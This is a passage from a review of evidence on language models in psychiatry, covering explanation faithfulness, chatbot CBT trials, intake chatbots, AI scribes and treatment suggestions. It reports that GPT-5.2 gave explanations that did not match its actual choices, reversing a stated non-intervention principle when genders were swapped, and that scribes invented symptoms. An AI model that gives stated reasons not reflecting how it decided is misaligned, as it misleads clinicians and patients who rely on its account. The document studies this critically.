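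The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other LLMs played the observer and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

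NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and A is the share of correct predictions. If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the NSG is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This result counts against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that LLMs have no access to the processes behind their output and so are unlikely to be genuinely introspective.

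However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The health questions in the study were also much simpler than a psychiatric assessment. They used profiles with a few facts, such as age and type of chest pain, and none concerned mental illness.

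### Clinicians' own reasons

Human clinicians also give reasons that do not reflect how they reached a judgement. People often misjudge what influenced their decisions, and a psychiatrist who forms an impression in the first minute may later describe it as a methodical check of the diagnostic criteria. It can therefore seem unfair to hold software to a higher standard.

The usual reply is that clinicians are accountable for their reasons. A patient, a colleague or a court can ask a psychiatrist to defend a diagnosis, and a licensing body can act on a poor answer. A psychiatrist who states a principle therefore has some incentive to follow it with the next patient, whereas GPT-5.2 faced no consequences when its answers departed from the principle it had stated. A widely used model would also repeat the same hidden shortcut in every clinic, while individual clinicians have different biases.

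Holding clinicians accountable does not ensure that the reasons they give are the ones behind their judgements. It also offers patients little protection if a clinician takes responsibility for a model's judgement because the explanation is convincing, and nobody has examined the judgement itself. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which they could never do with a psychiatrist, so models are in this respect easier to check. Clinicians' failings therefore do not justify leaving a model's explanations untested.

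### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers. Thirteen measured the effect of explanations on performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Explanations increased trust and related attitudes in four studies, decreased them in three and had no effect in three. Some of the decreases were desirable, because the explanations accompanied wrong advice and made clinicians more suspicious of it. In three other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

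Research on medical imaging looks more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But many of these studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians received both. Isolating the effect of the explanation requires a comparison group that receives the same prediction without an explanation.

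Trust is also easier to measure than good judgement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 of 57 studies reported greater trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, but only 11 recorded a favourable change in clinicians' behaviour. Little of this research applies directly to psychiatry. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 29 used images or video, three tested LLMs, and only one recruited mental health professionals as a distinct group.

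## Therapy by chatbot: what happens in a session and what trials found

Screening and diagnosis leave the treatment itself to people, but some chatbots deliver treatment too, usually in the form of CBT.

### A CBT exchange, step by step

Suppose a woman writes that her manager has not answered a report she sent two days ago, and that she feels sick with worry. A chatbot built for CBT might take her through four steps:

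1. To identify the thought, the chatbot asks what went through her mind when she last checked her email. She writes that the manager must think the report is useless and will fire her. She believes this "about 80%".
2. To test the thought, it asks for evidence on both sides. She remembers that the manager praised her last report and is often slow to reply. Perhaps the manager has not read it yet. Her belief drops to 40%.
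3. They plan an action that will show whether the thought is true. She will ask the manager for five minutes of feedback the next day, and she writes down her prediction that the manager will be angry.
4. The chatbot follows up by asking what happened and comparing it with the prediction.

The second step is easy to do badly. CBT therapists use guided discovery, asking questions that help clients find the evidence in their own lives. Assuring her that the report was excellent would be kind, but it would not test her thought or help her question the next one on her own. Hodson and Williamson (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?*, tested whether LLMs could recognise an unhelpful thought, examine it and reframe it. They concluded that the models made reasonable suggestions but should not lead the therapy.

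Developers also need to keep the steps in order. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven counsellors on a text-based support platform spent a year refining prompts for CBT, partly by using them on their own problems. Arthur Herbener, a psychology researcher at Aarhus University, used a second model to track the time and the conversation. It guided the chatbot from building rapport to describing the problem, trying a technique and closing the session (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle*).

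Some chatbots use other therapies. ChatMind follows solution-focused brief therapy, which spends less time on negative thoughts. It asks about the user's problem and hopes, then helps the user find a small step that would improve things.

### Trials of four chatbots

People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later without any treatment. The most useful result is therefore the difference in outcomes between people who received the chatbot and those who did not. Many trials account for natural recovery by using a waitlist control, a group that gets no treatment until the trial ends. But *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an advantage over a waitlist may also come from attention, novelty and hope.

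Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot with 210 American adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people the chatbot for eight weeks and sent them daily prompts to use it for the first four. The other 104 were on a waiting list. Dartmouth reports that after eight weeks, Therabot users' symptoms had fallen by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% among those at high risk of an eating disorder.

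Those percentages describe only the Therabot group, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), PHQ-9 depression scores fell in the first four weeks by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waitlist, a difference of 3.5 points. The waitlist group therefore improved 43% as much without the chatbot. Therabot's advantage was statistically significant for all three conditions at both four and eight weeks.

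Staff supervised Therabot. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Together, that is about one intervention for every four users. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

Nick Jacobson, Therabot's lead developer, compared the results with those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so this comparison relies on studies of other patients. The participants also rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had access to the chatbot. The MindSite News opinion piece *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* argues that symptom scores leave out much of what people want from therapy, such as understanding themselves and improving their relationships.

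Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues ran a larger trial of Kai, a chatbot that people use through messaging apps (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). They randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. After 12 weeks, students assigned to Kai improved by about two points more than the waitlist group on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 anxiety scale. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder did not differ between the groups.

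Kai also reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did. But the group therapy, a weekly 90-minute session led by licensed psychologists, did not reduce anxiety significantly more than waiting did (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). The result therefore does not show that Kai can match effective therapy. The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, lists a second planned experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

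Among students in the Kai trial who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of those with Kai fell below the cut-off, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. These figures sound more impressive than the trial's other results, but rates of this kind can exaggerate a modest difference, because a student who goes from just above the cut-off to just below it counts as recovered.

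Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the advantage in anxiety remained three months later, but by then about 35% of each group had dropped out. Shoshani is the chief psychologist of the company that runs Kai. The service has a human support team on call at all hours, as EurekAlert! notes, so this was another test of a chatbot with human backup.

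Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no treatment in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a three-week trial of 147 adults. Participants were not in psychiatric treatment and did not have to be depressed. The ChatMind group had nine structured sessions to complete. The ChatGPT group had nine conversations about whatever was bothering them, mostly with GPT-4o.

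PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than with no treatment. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's rigid format and the promo code needed to open the app may have put people off.

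Many people also dropped out of the trial, though the paper gives inconsistent figures. According to the text, 36% of the ChatMind group, 40% of the ChatGPT group and 35% of the untreated group did not complete the final survey, but a table gives dropout rates of 66%, 47% and 44%.

The trial of Limbic Care used a tougher comparison. McFadyen and colleagues recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores and gave them either the app or a PDF workbook for six weeks. Limbic's therapists wrote the workbook so that both groups had the same CBT lessons and exercises. The researchers encouraged everyone to use the material but paid them only for completing surveys.

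On average, the app group spent 61 minutes in the app over the six weeks, while the workbook group spent 16 minutes reading on screen. Yet PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook, and anxiety fell slightly more with the workbook. A Bayesian analysis found the results about six times as probable if the treatments were equally effective as if they were not. The two groups reported similar numbers of new health problems, none serious.

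Both groups might have improved without either treatment. McFadyen and colleagues argue against this, because the improvement was larger than is typical on a waitlist and people who used their material more improved faster. But the waitlist group in the Therabot trial improved by almost the same amount in four weeks, although its members may have been more depressed to begin with.

The table shows how many more points symptom scores fell in the first group named than in the second. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

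| Comparison | Length | Depression (PHQ-9) | Anxiety (GAD-7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot and waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.5 | – |
| ChatMind and no treatment | 3 weeks | 2.7 | 2.0* |
| ChatGPT and no treatment | 3 weeks | 2.5 | 1.4* |
| Kai and waitlist | 12 weeks | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Kai and group therapy | 12 weeks | Not significant | 2.2 |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2* | 0.6* |
| Limbic Care and PDF workbook | 6 weeks | 0.0* | −0.7* |

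For depression, the chatbots showed the largest benefit when compared with no treatment, and none clearly did better than another treatment. Most of the differences are also small. Kuta and colleagues put the smallest clinically important change at about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.7 on the GAD-7, and only Therabot's result for depression exceeds that. These results are averages, so some people in each trial may have benefited much more than others.

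### How well chatbots conduct a session

Researchers have also asked experts to rate what chatbots do in a session, usually with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The scale covers general skills, such as warmth and understanding, and CBT skills, such as guided discovery and using suitable techniques.

In the largest of these studies, which Limbic led and published in *Nature Medicine*, Rollwage and colleagues tested the Limbic Layer. They gave 227 people a live, unscripted session with an LLM, the same LLM plus the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated anonymised transcripts and scored the combined systems above both the LLMs alone and the human therapists, on general skills as well as CBT techniques. The participants rated the combined systems and the therapists about equally.

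Herbener's study was less favourable to the chatbot. It gave 65 university students with mild to moderate distress a single 30-minute session, and trained graduate students rated the transcripts on a scale that runs to 66 points, where 40 usually counts as competent. The chatbot reached that score in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the six best of those studies.

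The chatbot scored higher than the human practitioners on general skills such as empathy. It had more trouble identifying the beliefs behind a problem, guiding students to their own conclusions and adapting a technique to the person. The raters knew they were judging an AI, and the human scores came from other studies with different clients, so the comparison is rough.

In a third study, described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025), 75 professionals and trainees rated two text sessions, one by a human therapist and one by an AI, and favoured the human. Because they saw only one transcript from each, the result could reflect a particularly good therapist or a poor AI conversation.

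The studies disagree partly because they tested different systems. Herbener used a chatbot that ran on local hardware, while Rollwage and colleagues used leading commercial models with a clinical layer. The studies also differed in how they found their human therapists. All three used transcripts, which leave out a therapist's tone of voice and expression.

Even a reliable rating would not show that a session helped the client. Raters judge what the therapist or chatbot wrote, but recovery depends on what the client does in the following weeks. In the example of the worried employee, the chatbot could get full marks for planning the talk with her manager, and she might still avoid it. One session also leaves out the fourth step, in which the chatbot asks about the result. Herbener told Dolan that effectiveness probably also depends on clients' expectations and their relationship with the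 therapist. A warm sentence may mean less to clients who know that a machine wrote it.

In Limbic's own research, its layered system outscored licensed therapists in single sessions, but the app that uses the same kind of layer reduced symptoms no more than a PDF did. The app trial took place in 2024, so it may have tested an earlier version. Most participants also used the app lightly and skipped its guided sessions, which most resemble the sessions that clinicians rated. High ratings from clinicians therefore cannot predict how much an app will help people who use it alone at home.

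### What recovery rates among users can show

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations by 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in everyday life. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a Limbic press release published by City AM, presents this finding alongside the results of the experiment, although only the experiment was randomised.

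The layer operates mainly in structured sessions, so people largely determined their own exposure to it by choosing how to use the app. Those who complete structured exercises may be more motivated, be less ill or have more time than those who chat for a few minutes and stop. Some may also continue because they already feel better. The British patients in the data were receiving therapy from a human at the same time.

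An app with no effect could produce Limbic's figures. Suppose 60% of motivated people and 30% of everyone else recover, whether or not they use the app. If three-quarters of heavy users are motivated, the recovery rate among heavy users will be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%. If only a tenth of light users are motivated, the rate among light users will be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30%, or 33%. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as initial severity, but motivation is hard to measure.

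McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison when they planned their trial, using the records of 240 patients at a British therapy service that offered Limbic Care. Based on the difference between the 147 who had chosen to install the app and the 93 who had never logged in, they expected an advantage of 0.8 points on the GAD-7. This advantage did not appear when they assigned people at random. The app group improved by 0.7 points less than the workbook group, a difference within the range of chance. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because the patients in the records were also seeing therapists and those without the app had no workbook.

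The same caution applies to a press release on ChannelBiz that credits the app with 25% higher recovery rates and 23% lower dropout in British therapy services. It also applies to the emotional bond that users report. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot improved more, but people may also feel closer to a chatbot because they are getting better.

### Why the pooled results clash

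A meta-analysis combines trials that used different questionnaires, so it needs a common unit. Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person:

d = (difference between groups) / (standard deviation)

In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the PHQ-9 standard deviation was about 5.7 points, so ChatMind's advantage of 2.67 points gives a d of 0.47. Hedges' g is d with a small correction for small trials. In the table, positive numbers mean that the chatbot group had fewer symptoms, although researchers often report a reduction in symptoms as a negative number. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

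| Meta-analysis | Compared with | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026, CBT chatbots | Books, usual care or waitlist | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| October 2026, students | Waitlist or low-intensity materials | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
| October 2026, students | Another chatbot | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) | −0.19 (−0.94 to 0.56) |
| December 2025, rule-based | Mixed | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
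| December 2025, LLM-based | Mixed | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The November figures come from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, in which Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 people. They found that chatbots reduced depression (d = −0.40) but had almost no effect on anxiety. Given the spread of scores in Kuta and colleagues' trial, a reduction of that size would be about 2.3 points on the PHQ-9. Shao and colleagues, who produced the October figures, found that chatbots helped students with both conditions more than a waitlist or simple reading material did.

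The two teams disagree about anxiety largely because they combined different trials. Shao and colleagues included the Kai trial, which had 664 students in its chatbot and waitlist groups and probably dominates their averages. Yuan and colleagues' ten trials do not include Kai, Therabot, Limbic Care or ChatMind. Eight of the ten tested retrieval-based chatbots, which select from prepared replies. Their average is therefore weak evidence about the kind of chatbot most people now use.

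Yuan and colleagues offer another reason for the weak effect on anxiety. Treatment for anxiety often relies on exposure, in which people face what they fear in small steps, and only one of their trials included it. A chatbot that mainly helps people challenge thoughts and plan activities is better suited to depression.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tried to compare the effects of the two kinds of chatbot. The LLM-based ones had larger average effects, but this result is based on only three studies for depression and five for anxiety. The confidence intervals are so wide that they include both a very large benefit and some harm. Campellone and colleagues' direct comparison of two versions of Woebot was too short to show which kind works better.

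Results also vary with the comparison group, though not always in the expected direction. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, chatbots had a larger effect on depression when the comparison group read a self-help book (0.53) than when it was on a waitlist (0.19). This is probably because the trials differed in other ways, since reading a self-help book is unlikely to be worse than doing nothing. In four of the five book trials, the average age was under 27, while the waitlist trials include one from Malawi with 487 people and an effect of only 0.07.

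Shao and colleagues found only two trials that compared one chatbot with another. Both compared MYLO, a program that helps students solve problems, with Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA. MYLO did no better, and the averages slightly favoured ELIZA. The result is very uncertain because the trials had so few students, but it suggests that part of a chatbot's effect may come from users putting a problem into words.

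Both teams rated the certainty of their evidence as low, and Shao and colleagues rated it as very low for the comparison with other chatbots. Yuan and colleagues also found signs that small trials with disappointing results may be missing from the literature. Their prediction interval for depression runs from a large benefit (d = −1.09) to a modest harm (0.30), so a new chatbot may not help despite the average benefit.

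### Whether specialised chatbots treat people better than general ones

Developers of specialised chatbots argue that a chatbot can converse fluently without providing treatment. Heinz and colleagues write in the Therabot trial paper, quoted in Psychiatric News, that companion chatbots can be engaging but have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical-level symptoms. Jacobson says it is easy to release a demonstration that looks great at first glance, but the safety and effectiveness of such products are not well established. Limbic argues that general-purpose models miss emotional cues, reinforce harmful beliefs and lack the structure of therapy.

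The Limbic Layer study is the strongest evidence for this view because it compared the same LLMs with and without the specialised component, and the raters did not know which they were judging. Older evidence comes from a 2022 trial of XiaoE, a Chinese CBT chatbot, which Yuan and colleagues cite as a sign that chatbots based on an established therapy may work somewhat better than unstructured ones. However, the general chatbot in that trial predated ChatGPT and was much weaker than today's models.

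Sceptics can point out that ChatMind and ChatGPT had nearly the same effect on depression symptoms in Kuta and colleagues' study. Among people who completed the programme as planned, ChatGPT did slightly better. Many people already use a general chatbot, and its developer keeps improving it, so a specialised product has to offer enough extra benefit to justify a separate app. So far, no trial has shown such a benefit in patients' symptoms.

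But the ChatMind trial was too small to show that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in PHQ-9 scores runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, so detecting a modest advantage of 0.2 would take about 400 per group. This trial had 44 people with ChatMind and 60 with ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues had based their sample size on a very large effect of 1.24.

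The result also applies to only one kind of specialisation. ChatMind's developers adapted a generative model through prompts and a special architecture. Therabot was trained on therapy dialogues, but Kuta and colleagues do not mention any such training for ChatMind. Average symptom scores cannot show whether a chatbot is safe, because a rare but dangerous reply would hardly change them. The ChatMind trial recorded no safety incidents in either group, but it excluded people in psychiatric treatment and was far too small to detect rare harms.

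A fairer test would compare the same LLM with and without the specialised components, and follow patients' symptoms for several months. Rollwage and colleagues compared session ratings this way, but none of these trials has done so for recovery.

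## Help for clinicians: intake, notes and treatment decisions

Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, cite estimates that doctors spend between a third and two-thirds of their working day on electronic records. Language models can take over some of the routine work at almost every stage of a patient's care, from first contact to discharge.

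| Stage | What the model receives | What it produces | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referral | The patient's answers in a chat | A referral record with questionnaire scores | The clinician who assesses the patient |
| Triage | A referral or emergency record | A category or level of urgency | The triage clinician |
| Session notes | A recording or transcript | A structured note | The clinician who held the session |
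| Treatment choice | A case description, sometimes with guidelines | Suggested medicines or therapies | The prescriber or therapist |
| Messages between sessions | The patient's message and the treatment programme | A draft reply | The therapist |
| Discharge | Information about the case | A letter or summary | The doctor responsible |

Most studies of the written tasks evaluated the model's drafts before any clinician had corrected them, so they cannot show how many errors would remain after a clinician's review.

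### Self-referral and intake

People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a National Health Service (NHS) programme for anxiety and depression. About 40% of its services use Limbic Access, an intake chatbot from the company behind the Limbic Layer, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

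The chatbot opens on a service's website and checks that the person is old enough and lives in the right area. After collecting contact details, it offers further questions, including those in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. It adds the answers to the patient's record, along with a summary of the problems and some possible diagnoses. A clinician can read this before the assessment but still makes the diagnosis.

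*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who used the chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes, such as a phone call, a web form or a family doctor's referral. Each patient entered one of nine services run by the same provider between November 2021 and August 2022, so the data predate ChatGPT. In the table, "reliable recovery" means a clear drop in symptoms, such as six points on the PHQ-9, and a final score below the clinical cut-off.

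| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Reliable recovery | 58.0% | 27.4% |

The provider used patients' answers to book shorter assessments for milder cases, and it let chatbot users choose an appointment immediately. These two decisions probably explain part of the time saved, and an online form with the same questions could have supported both.

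The difference in recovery is harder to credit to the chatbot, because patients chose their own route and the chatbot users were slightly less ill. The researchers adjusted for severity, but they had no demographic data on the other patients and could not measure anyone's motivation. Among chatbot users who skipped the clinical questions, 46.9% recovered, although clinicians knew little more about them in advance than about patients from other routes. That figure is rough, because only 153 of these people had finished treatment, but it suggests that much of the gap came from differences between the patients.

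If the chatbot had raised recovery by 30 percentage points among the third of patients who used it, the rate for all patients would have risen by about ten points. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2026) summarises another study of Limbic Access, in which the recovery rate rose from 47.1% to 48.9% after services introduced the chatbot. The two studies may have defined recovery differently, but an effect of about two points is much more plausible than one of 30.

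The evidence that the chatbot improves access is better, because it comes from comparing whole services. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues studied 129,400 patients in 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% in services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% in the others, according to *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, an article about the study. The increase was 40% among Black people, 39% among Asian people and 179% among non-binary people, though a few extra referrals can produce a large percentage increase in a small group. Patients' feedback suggested that some found it easier to approach a service without having to talk to a person. However, a referral does not guarantee treatment. Limbic employed everyone who wrote the access study and most of those who wrote the 2023 paper.

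NICE's advisers noticed the same problem when they assessed Limbic Access and a similar tool from Wysa. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, most of the evidence came from the companies or from papers written largely by their staff, and the net time saved was uncertain. Experts also warned that the software's selection of information might steer a clinician towards the wrong diagnosis. The committee considered the risk low, partly because a clinician still assesses the patient and people can refer themselves in other ways.

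The tools are also cheap. Limbic Access costs between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral. If the NHS values a year in full health at £20,000, a gain of less than three hours (0.0003 years) is worth £6. NICE's *Recommendations* allow services to use both tools for three years while the companies gather better evidence, including on whether the tools improve clinicians' decisions.

### Triage and the F1 score

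Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs help and where they should get it. In one study reviewed by Leung and colleagues, a model sorted emergency records into mental and physical health problems with an F1 score of 0.93, judged against expert clinicians' labels. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is also called positive predictive value, and recall is also called sensitivity. Suppose 100 records concern mental health, and the model flags 100 records as doing so, 93 of them correctly. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.93. If precision is 0.90 but recall is only 0.50, F1 is 0.64, which is lower than their simple average of 0.70. A model therefore needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

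The model performed worse when it had to sort the records into more specific categories. Two psychiatric disorders may look much the same in a short emergency note, while a record about panic looks very different from one about a broken wrist. In other tests, GPT-4 models agreed substantially with clinicians about psychiatric emergencies but rated some cases as more urgent than they were. Overestimating urgency is safer than underestimating it, but it can delay care for people who need it more.

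### Notes from a recorded session

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to correct. Gülegen and colleagues tested one on six simulated psychiatric admission interviews in German. OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, transcribed the recordings. GPT-4 then summarised the transcripts in five-minute segments, and the software used the summaries to fill in a standard form. The interviewers also wrote their own reports. Two raters checked both kinds of report against the recordings on 209 items, such as whether the patient used alcohol or had visual hallucinations.

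On average, the AI reports missed 33.5 items and the human reports missed 6.3. The AI reports also contained more items that the recording did not support (13.2, compared with 7.0), but this difference could be due to chance. The table shows F1 scores for six sections and for the whole report. Psychopathology is the clinician's description of the patient's mental state, including mood, thinking and perception.

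| Section | AI report | Human report |
|---|---|---|
| Family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical history | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Medication | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Current complaints | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Psychiatric history | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Psychopathology | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Whole report | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The scribe did best on facts that patients state outright, such as a relative's illness. It did much worse where a psychiatrist has to interpret what the patient says and how they say it. One report listed hallucinations that the patient did not have.

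Some errors began in the transcript. A patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a concentration test, but the transcript left out the last two letters. In another interview, the scribe changed "months" to "years", which hid the link between a patient's break-up and the start of her depression. The scribe also correctly recorded that a patient had not remembered all three words in a memory test, although the interviewer had recorded that she had.

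Six acted interviews are too few to give precise error rates, and at least one author is affiliated with the scribe's developer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, which covered 12,999 sentences from clinical notes. It found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At that hallucination rate, about a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination, assuming the errors are independent.

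An AI scribe's wording can be both useful and misleading. A clinician interviewed for *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* had asked a patient about hearing voices and was pleased that the note said "denied auditory hallucinations". This is the standard clinical phrase, but a colleague who reads it may assume that the assessment involved more than one plain question.

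Physicians and psychologists in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* generally liked the scribe's notes, but rated them lower for thoroughness and accuracy than for clarity. Whether scribes save time is less certain. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* cites one study in which clinicians spent five minutes less per visit on the electronic record and another that found little change in productivity.

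### Why the evidence on documentation is stronger

Leung and colleagues used GRADE, a system for judging how far to trust a body of research, and rated the certainty of the evidence above "low" only for documentation. Five of the six documentation studies used real records or transcripts, and their results were fairly consistent. The other tasks had mixed results, few studies, or mostly constructed cases. A higher rating for documentation would have required studies of models in use, and none of the six studies did this.

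The rating applies less well to a scribe that has to describe a patient's mental state from a conversation. That task is harder than those in most of the six studies, where the model started from text that a clinician had already written. GPT-4o identified the type of substance in addiction notes with an F1 of 0.97 and extracted the exact time since last use in 96% of cases. Another model estimated symptom severity from the records of patients taking clozapine, an antipsychotic, and its scores reflected their improvement.

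### Treatment suggestions

In one study in the review, GPT-4 often selected suitable antidepressants, but many of its answers also included poor choices or contraindicated drugs, which a particular patient should not take, for example because of another illness. Adding guidelines to the prompt greatly improved a model's choices for bipolar disorder, though some inappropriate treatments remained. In constructed cases of depression, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended psychotherapy more often, and medication less often, than primary care physicians did.

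None of the decision-support studies followed patients whose doctors had used a model's advice. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors, also describes the evidence for real-world benefit as limited.

Recommending a treatment is harder than extracting a fact because the answer is not in the text. A model that lists a patient's medicines only has to find them in the note. To recommend a new one, it must combine the patient's history with knowledge about drugs, and an important fact may be missing because nobody asked about it. A doctor can confirm an extracted dose in seconds, but has to think through the whole decision again to check a recommendation. Researchers also struggle to score recommendations, since two good psychiatrists may choose different treatments for the same patient.

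Omissions are harder to catch with a transcript than unsupported additions. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar medicine in a note can look for it in the transcript, but to notice a medicine that the model left out, the doctor has to read the transcript or remember the conversation. In Gülegen and colleagues' test, the scribe omitted items more than twice as often as it added unsupported ones.

### Replies in internet-delivered CBT

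In internet-delivered CBT, patients work through lessons and exercises online while a therapist supports them, largely through written messages. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, tested whether an LLM could draft the therapist's replies. They wrote five messages from fictitious patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Experienced therapists took a median of 18 minutes to answer each message.

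The researchers ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on local hardware, which would let a clinic keep patients' messages in-house. They gave the model a shortened version of the treatment programme, basic facts about the patient and the message, and used its first answer each time without editing it.

Fifty-four psychologists and doctors rated the replies without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, overall quality averaged 4.00 for the LLM and 3.96 for the therapists. The therapists scored slightly higher for helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85). The LLM scored higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08), which was the only statistically significant difference. Raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the LLM's, often because the human ones were less polished.

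The raters' comments were less favourable to the LLM than their scores. They found its replies well written but sometimes generic, and so sympathetic that they failed to challenge the patient. In CBT, a reply that only comforts someone may encourage them to keep avoiding what they fear. Raters praised the therapists' replies for concrete suggestions that fitted the patient. But only 30 raters left comments, and people may be more likely to comment when they have a complaint.

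The pilot did not measure whether drafts save time. Therapists would still have to read and revise them, and Lamm and colleagues cite a study of medical messages in which AI drafts did not reduce the time spent on each message. They also warn that therapists might start to accept drafts uncritically.

### Discharge letters and notes for patients

In another study that Leung and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 wrote psychiatric discharge summaries much faster than doctors and psychotherapists did, and the quality was similar. But the study compared summaries for only two constructed cases.

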